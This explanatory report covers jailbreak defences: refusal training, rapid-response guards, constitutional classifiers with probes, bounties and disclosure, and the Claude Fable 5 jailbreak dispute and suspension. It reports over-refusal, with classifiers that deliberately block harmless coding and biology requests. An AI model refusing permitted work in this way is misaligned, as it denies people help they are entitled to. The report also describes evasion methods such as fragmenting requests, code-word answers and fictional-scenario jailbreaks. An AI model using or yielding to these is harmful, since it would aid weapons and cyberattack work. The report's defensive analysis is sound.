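Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result against prompt injection in a newer tracker from the safety company Gray Swan. Attackers compromised it within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Prompt injection is a different threat from a user's own jailbreak, so this doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks weren't designed to detect.

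## How developers turn published jailbreaks into defences

A developer can respond to a published jailbreak by blocking that one prompt or by screening every exchange for harmful content. Screening can also stop attacks that nobody has published yet, but it takes longer to build and can block more harmless requests. Blocking a single prompt only helps once the developer knows about the jailbreak, and researchers who want to report one often have nowhere to send it.

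### Blocking the text and retraining the model

The quickest response is to block the exact text of the prompt, as OpenAI apparently did with the best-known machine-optimised string. The developer doesn't have to change the model, and the block causes almost no false positives because hardly anyone would type that text for a harmless reason. But an attacker may only need to change a few words, as Mindgard did when it retested its image prompt on ChatGPT.

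Adding the jailbreak to refusal training may also teach the model to refuse similar prompts. This is slower, because the developer has to retrain the model and check that nothing else got worse. For instance, if the jailbreak used a film script, the model may start refusing harmless film scripts.

Refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* explains that developers can also extend this training to later parts of the answer, so that a model can still stop after it has begun to comply.

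Refusal training may add little protection against people who have already learned to get round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled prompts from people who had attacked one of Anthropic's models for money, and tried the prompts on versions with different defences. They succeeded 16% of the time on a version without refusal training and 14% on a version with it. Both rates are low, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The attackers had also written the prompts for a model that already had refusal training, so the test understates how well such training works against cruder attacks.

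### Turning one example into a thousand

A developer can generate variants of a single jailbreak and train a classifier on them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six kinds of attack, including Crescendo and encoding. The researchers gave a language model one successful example of each kind. The model summarised how the attack worked, then wrote versions of it for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per kind. The researchers then trained a guard, a small model that checks the user's input, on these variants and on harmless requests.

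The researchers tested the guard in front of three models, including GPT-4o. Training reduced the success rate of new attacks of the kinds the guard had seen by 99.6% on average. For variants it had not seen, such as Morse code when it had only seen other ciphers, training reduced the success rate by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the guard only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% after the full 1,000 attempts at generating variants.

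Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same material. These rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. They lost much more of their effectiveness against unseen variants than the trained guard did, as one would expect from a method that matches only wording.

The guard refused few more harmless requests, but this was a fairly easy test. The researchers set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and they took harmless requests for both training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues suspect this partly explains the good result.

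The unseen variants were still variants of known attacks. A new kind of attack would work until the developer noticed it, and the study assumes that developers can detect harmful answers after sending them. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs many exchanges, because the developer might fix the weakness before the attacker has finished. No developer can make a model unhackable, so The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* emphasises how severe a breach is and how fast the countermeasures come.

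### Screening the exchange, whatever the prompt looks like

A classifier that judges the content of an exchange doesn't need an example of a particular jailbreak to catch it. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers, after the "constitution" that Sharma and colleagues wrote for them, a plain-language list of what to allow and block. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.

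A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for the items on the list. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, put them inside known jailbreaks, and had a model write new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Published jailbreaks were therefore still useful as training material. The researchers trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, and added harmless text to the training data to reduce false positives.

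After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can read the answer as the model writes it, but the system can't take back text it has already shown. During testing, an error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which for a while made one attacker's report look like a universal jailbreak.

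Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. Nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, the best attacker got answers to six questions, across several reports. On the sample of attack prompts described earlier, the input classifier cut the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

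But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version for chemical weapons alone. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a test using attack techniques absent from its training data, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. When the rules covered the wider set of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

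The best-known results describe two different systems. The heavier version withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people. The lighter version used little compute and refused few requests, but it faced only automated tests. Nobody had yet shown that a single system could withstand that much human attack while keeping compute and refusals low.

Partial protection can still be valuable if a dangerous task has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, but only as an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. An attacker might also know some of the steps already.

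### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a longer text, such as a computer program, and have the model put them back together. They could also get the model to answer in code words, so that its output looked harmless to the output classifier. Both tricks tend to make the answers worse. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this sort and to 49% under another. The smaller drop is more worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

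The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It can detect that an innocent word in the answer stands for a chemical if the user's message set up the substitution. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the two together use 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because an alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal.

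In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while processing the text. It multiplies each of these internal values (a) by a weight learned in training (w) and adds the results to a constant (b):

Probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The probe adds almost no computation. In one worked example from Cunningham and colleagues, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe uses an average over recent tokens, so one odd word is less likely to trigger it. When the average is high enough, the main classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

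In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
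| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in at least half the usual detail.

The final system uses about a twenty-ninth as much compute as the earlier design. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving, but they measure it against the exchange classifier, which uses more compute than the earlier design. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. The first and last systems in the table had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and if both were equally vulnerable per query, there would still be about a 15% chance that the last had at most one. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for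 the two-stage system that has no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Most of the drop in refusals came before Cunningham and colleagues added the exchange classifier and the probe. They compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured only 0.073% for their own implementation of the earlier design.

An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused, since most people never ask about toxins. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions. In September 2026 Anthropic said its latest models restrict a wide range of biological research with both peaceful and military uses, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Security work has a similar problem. In June 2026 Willison quoted an argument that a developer can't block certain requests to fix software flaws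 without making the model worse at defending software.

The method also suits a permissive company, because the constitution can be limited to the most dangerous subjects. A promise of fewer refusals therefore does little to justify weak defences on those subjects.

### Public collections and paid bounties

Developers can learn about new attacks from people who publish them. One of the best-known is an anonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who posts jailbreaks on social media and keeps a public collection sorted by developer. Attackers can use such a collection once a chatbot launches, but the company can test the chatbot against it first. Sharma and colleagues give Pliny's "God-Mode" jailbreak as an example of a universal attack, although it was not among the strategies that worked on their prototype.

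In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a new universal jailbreak technique but decided to withhold it. The claim is unverified, and outsiders can't test it without the technique. The researcher who tried one prompt on 23 models also kept the prompt secret, but the published success rates for each model give readers much more evidence.

Paid bounties give people who find jailbreaks a reason to tell the developer first. Anthropic has argued that without bounties, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that no other leading developer offers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Neither author is a neutral observer, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which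 tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting a jailbreak himself.

Researchers accepted into these two programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder should keep a dangerous prompt secret until the developer has fixed the weakness, but they object that these agreements have no end date. In conventional software security, finders have usually waited a few months before publishing and have been able to warn other affected companies in the meantime.

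The agreements are a particular problem when one jailbreak works on several chatbots. Someone who reports it to one developer may not be free to tell the others, so the report can protect one product and leave the rest exposed.

The developer also grades each report, often by criteria the finder can't see. It has a reason to give low grades, because it wants to advertise that its model withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic has helped publish a common severity framework for cyberattack jailbreaks. It also has a more open reporting programme for such jailbreaks on one model, Claude Fable 5. That programme pays nothing, but anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, warn other companies, and publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

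### Legal risk and unanswered reports

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's reason is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support this for variants of known attacks, but much less for new attacks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons instead, they found no way to describe how a jailbreak works and no promise of a response.

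xAI tells people to send such reports to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with evidence that Grok had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Mindgard had the same experience in June 2026. xAI may still act on such reports, as it perhaps did with the prompt that the researcher tried on 23 models. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether a fix is coming, and may decide to publish.

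Finders also take a legal risk, because deliberately seeking harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Companies often promise not to pursue security researchers who follow the rules of a reporting programme, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. xAI's August 2026 policy adds to the risk by banning jailbreaking without written consent. Developers may have legal worries too, since a record of a known weakness could help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this might encourage companies to ignore reports, which is plausible, but they don't show that any company has done so for this reason.

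Someone who finds a jailbreak can also report it through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed on reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. CERT/CC's public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. In one, called Inception, the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario, then adapts it into another where the chatbot has no safeguards. Companies altered their services in response.

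In December 2026 a security researcher complained that the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that links to IEEE Spectrum. In July, the researcher and colleagues from CERT had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic labelled those two "resolved", but a few days before the company's stock market flotation, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic didn't respond to reports about it.

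This is only the researcher's account, and without Anthropic's it is hard to know what went wrong. If the researcher is right, even a block on the exact text would have stopped these prompts. Anthropic might have fixed an older model and failed to carry the fix over to its successor, or it might have decided that the answers weren't dangerous enough to block. Across all the chatbots, the seven jailbreaks produced material ranging from Molotov cocktail recipes to advice on enriching uranium, so how serious the complaint is depends on what Inception got from Claude.

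### Whether to publish a working jailbreak

The case for publishing a jailbreak is strongest when a company ignores private reports, because a working prompt in public puts more pressure on it to act than an email does. Publication also reaches every developer at once, including those a non-disclosure agreement would have excluded, and gives them an example from which to generate variants. Users can also check a company's safety claims before they rely on its product.

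But attackers get a published jailbreak on the same day as developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. The danger is greatest for less defended products, whose developers may be slow to notice a published jailbreak or may not try to fix it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered every request under a jailbreak that someone had posted for an earlier DeepSeek model. Publishing that jailbreak didn't protect DeepSeek's users, though it may have helped a more careful developer protect its own.

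FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with recombined public techniques, so publishing another role-play prompt would add little to what attackers can already do to those models. A new technique that also worked on the best-defended models would help attackers a great deal, so it makes sense to withhold it until there is a fix, as long as the finder tells the developers about it.

Finders can also publish the success rates and general mechanism first, and hold back the working prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would grade each report, notify all affected developers together and let the finder publish after a fixed period. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process but still relies on developers to respond.

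## Claude Fable 5: jailbreak reports, suspension and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and presented it as unusually well guarded, almost the opposite of how xAI had launched Grok. People attacked it at once. A well-known hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and researchers at Amazon separately found a way past some of its safeguards. The Amazon report led to a US government order, and Anthropic withdrew the model for 19 days.

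### A cautious launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had already used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Finding such flaws would also help someone planning a cyberattack.

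Anthropic made Fable 5 for general use, so it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier blocks a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

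### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, the anonymous hacker who keeps a public collection of jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used prompting methods involving several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

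Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. In its view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Opus 4.8 may have written some of the answers after a classifier blocked the request, though Anthropic didn't give that explanation.

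If Pliny got Fable 5 to answer questions it should have refused, that is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the answers were harmless. Anthropic used a narrower definition, which requires an attack to give real help with something dangerous. Readers can't tell from Pliny's screenshots whether the attack met that definition, because the screenshots don't show which model answered or how much an expert would learn from the full reply. The leaked system prompt matters less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway.

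*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a very short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, takes the opposite view. It describes Fable 5's guardrails against cyberattacks and says the restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic disputes how useful the results were to an attacker, and the post offers no evidence on that point.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

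Amazon is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government used its export-control powers, which let it restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

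The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's description of the Amazon report changed between June 12, the day of the order, and June 30. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from June 12, describes a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It presents the method as little more than a request to check and repair one program's code, and doesn't mention exploit code. Anthropic's longer account from June 30, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), does mention exploit code. The company might have left it out at first or learned of it later. In the June 12 statement, it said that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

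### A wide safety margin

Most public information about the safeguards comes from Anthropic. The company says it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these extra refusals a safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

As a hypothetical example, suppose users send 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, a classifier might block 90 of the harmful requests and 99 (1%) of the harmless ones. With a wider margin, it might block 99 of the harmful requests and 990 (10%) of the harmless ones. The number of harmful requests that get through falls from ten to one, but 891 more harmless requests get no answer from the model.

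After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, or testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
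| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, with some false positives |

Finding a flaw is high risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, so the boundary between high and low risk depends partly on other companies' products. This rule is hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to check some code doesn't show how well hidden the flaws are. Anthropic therefore blocks many of the doubtful requests. Musk's rule that Grok should tell users what a reasonable web search would turn up had a similar problem.

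### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Nobody had reported a universal one by then, and the July test reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found none either.

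The margin should make serious jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 for danger and blocks anything above 0.5. An attacker whose request scores 0.8 has to disguise it enough to lower the score to 0.5. If Anthropic lowers the cut-off to 0.2, the disguise has to be much better. But the classifier now also blocks a harmless request that scores 0.25, and a slight change of wording may get that request through.

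A wide margin therefore probably produces more minor jailbreaks, because it creates many refusals that are easy to get around and prevent little harm. A count of reported jailbreaks would make a model with a wide margin look worse than a permissive one that answers the same requests directly.

Anthropic's classification of the Amazon report is debatable. The company calls it a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That description fits finding the vulnerabilities, if other models could find them too. But Fable 5 also wrote exploit code in one case, and Anthropic's own list classes exploit development as high-risk dual use. The company's definition of a minor jailbreak could cover this, since it allows for some ambiguous behaviour. However, Anthropic published the detailed list only after it had judged the report, and it had an obvious interest in a low severity rating.

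### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's main evidence is a test of whether other models could reproduce Amazon's results. Anthropic says that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. It names eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

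Anthropic also said in its statement on the day of the order that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. If so, Amazon had to jailbreak Fable 5 to get what GPT-5.5 users could get by asking. In Adversa AI's 2024 test, by contrast, Grok gave bomb-making information without a jailbreak.

If Anthropic ran the test fairly, the outcome is good evidence that the specific results in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts or the number of attempts. The test also doesn't show how far the method could have gone. A weak model and a strong one can both find an easy flaw, and the government may have been concerned about whether the same prompts would let Fable 5 find a difficult one. To find out, testers would have to use Amazon's method on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

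Anthropic also writes that CAISI, the government body that compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, tested both the original and the repaired safeguards, and that its researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This verdict is second-hand, and Anthropic gives no figures from the tests. It is also slightly odd, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. The two positions are compatible if the department thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

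### The government's reasons and outside views

The government cited national security. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details, so it had to infer that the concern was a jailbreak. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that talks had led to "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the 26 June letter.

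The article treats Amazon's finding more seriously than Anthropic does, describing it as information about how to conduct a cyberattack. It still criticises the government for intervening without a predictable process, and says this was the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model. The article's publisher is not fully independent either, because its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

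Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process with clear rules. It argued that if every developer had to recall models over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. GPT-5.6 Sol gives this argument some support, since OpenAI released that model after fixing the universal jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported.

But the same standard need not apply to every model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A failure of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore do more damage than the same failure in another model. That is a reasonable argument for investigating even a minor bypass, but a weaker one for an immediate order aimed at foreign nationals, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American attacker.

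### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Peng and colleagues' work on rapid response suggests that training on generated variants of an attack can also stop similar attacks, but Anthropic reports no block rate for those.

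The classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test. A user who tries Amazon's technique may therefore get much the same result from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the new classifier adds little protection against the reported behaviour. It would mainly stop people from extending the technique to flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

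Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before the suspension. Within days of its return, some users complained that coding was more restricted and that basic biology questions were blocked. The biology complaints are harder to attribute to the new classifier, which Anthropic described as a cybersecurity measure. The company said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate work more accurately.

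### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over the Amazon report was largely about severity, and developers and governments had no common way to measure it. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
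- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique in the first place.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 without further scoring.

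The next table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, taking Anthropic's account as correct, and to an imaginary jailbreak at the other extreme.

| Criterion | Amazon's finding | A universal jailbreak posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because weaker models gave the same results | Large, with attacks that no other public model can produce |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but perhaps only one kind of task | Many unrelated kinds of attack |
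| Ease of weaponization | Unclear, although the model wrote exploit code for one flaw | High, because one prompt works almost every time |
| Discoverability | Probably high, if it amounts to asking for code repairs | High, because anyone can copy it |
| Level | 0 | 4 |

Amazon's finding gets level 0 even if anyone could discover and use it, so the rating depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models, which changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious. IT Brief New Zealand explains that the same jailbreak would bring no capability gain today, because scanners and existing models already find the flaw.

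This makes sense as a measure of the extra harm one jailbreak can do, but it also makes a jailbreak's severity depend on other companies' safeguards. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop to level 0 without any improvement by Anthropic.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports a common scale for scoring jailbreaks because security teams can't eliminate them and need to decide which to deal with first. CVSS is the scoring system these teams already use for software flaws.

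In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each gets a score from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, and capability gain again limits the final rating. The Forum says a zero doesn't mean a company can ignore the jailbreak. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

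Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that one came from the other. Both cover only cyberattacks, so neither would settle the argument over Pliny's answers about chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic also opened its unpaid programme for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5, using HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. It said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the cyberattack programme more open than the one for biological and chemical weapons because of outside pressure after the suspension, since the difference in risk doesn't seem to explain it. Anthropic announced the programme on the day the controls ended, which is consistent with their explanation.

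### Did strict refusals invite the attacks?

Fable 5 doesn't fit well with the idea that promising a permissive chatbot attracts jailbreaks, because Anthropic had promised a restrictive one. Pliny spoke of liberating the model, so its restrictions were part of the stated motive. A chatbot with fewer restrictions gives an attacker with this motive less reason to jailbreak it.

That motive can't explain every jailbreak, since Pliny's collection covers many developers' models, including ones that aren't strict. Amazon's researchers probably had a different reason to test Fable 5. Amazon was already working with Anthropic to secure software, and nothing in the published accounts suggests the researchers objected to the refusals.

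Fable 5 was also an attractive target because of the underlying model's capabilities. Someone looking for new software flaws would gain more from jailbreaking Fable 5 than from using a weaker chatbot that refuses nothing. And when a company advertises its strongest safeguards yet, one apparent failure is newsworthy, much as a refusal from Grok was after xAI had promised answers.

A wide safety margin also gives some ordinary users a reason to look for a way around it. A programmer who means no harm may reword a blocked debugging request until it works. The switch to Opus 4.8 should reduce that temptation, because the programmer still gets an answer, which may be good enough for routine work.

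Anthropic could measure this by comparing the rate of jailbreak attempts per user before and after 1 July, when users returned to the same underlying model with stricter classifiers. The comparison would be rough, because the first period lasted only three days and the suspension had made Fable 5 famous for being jailbroken.
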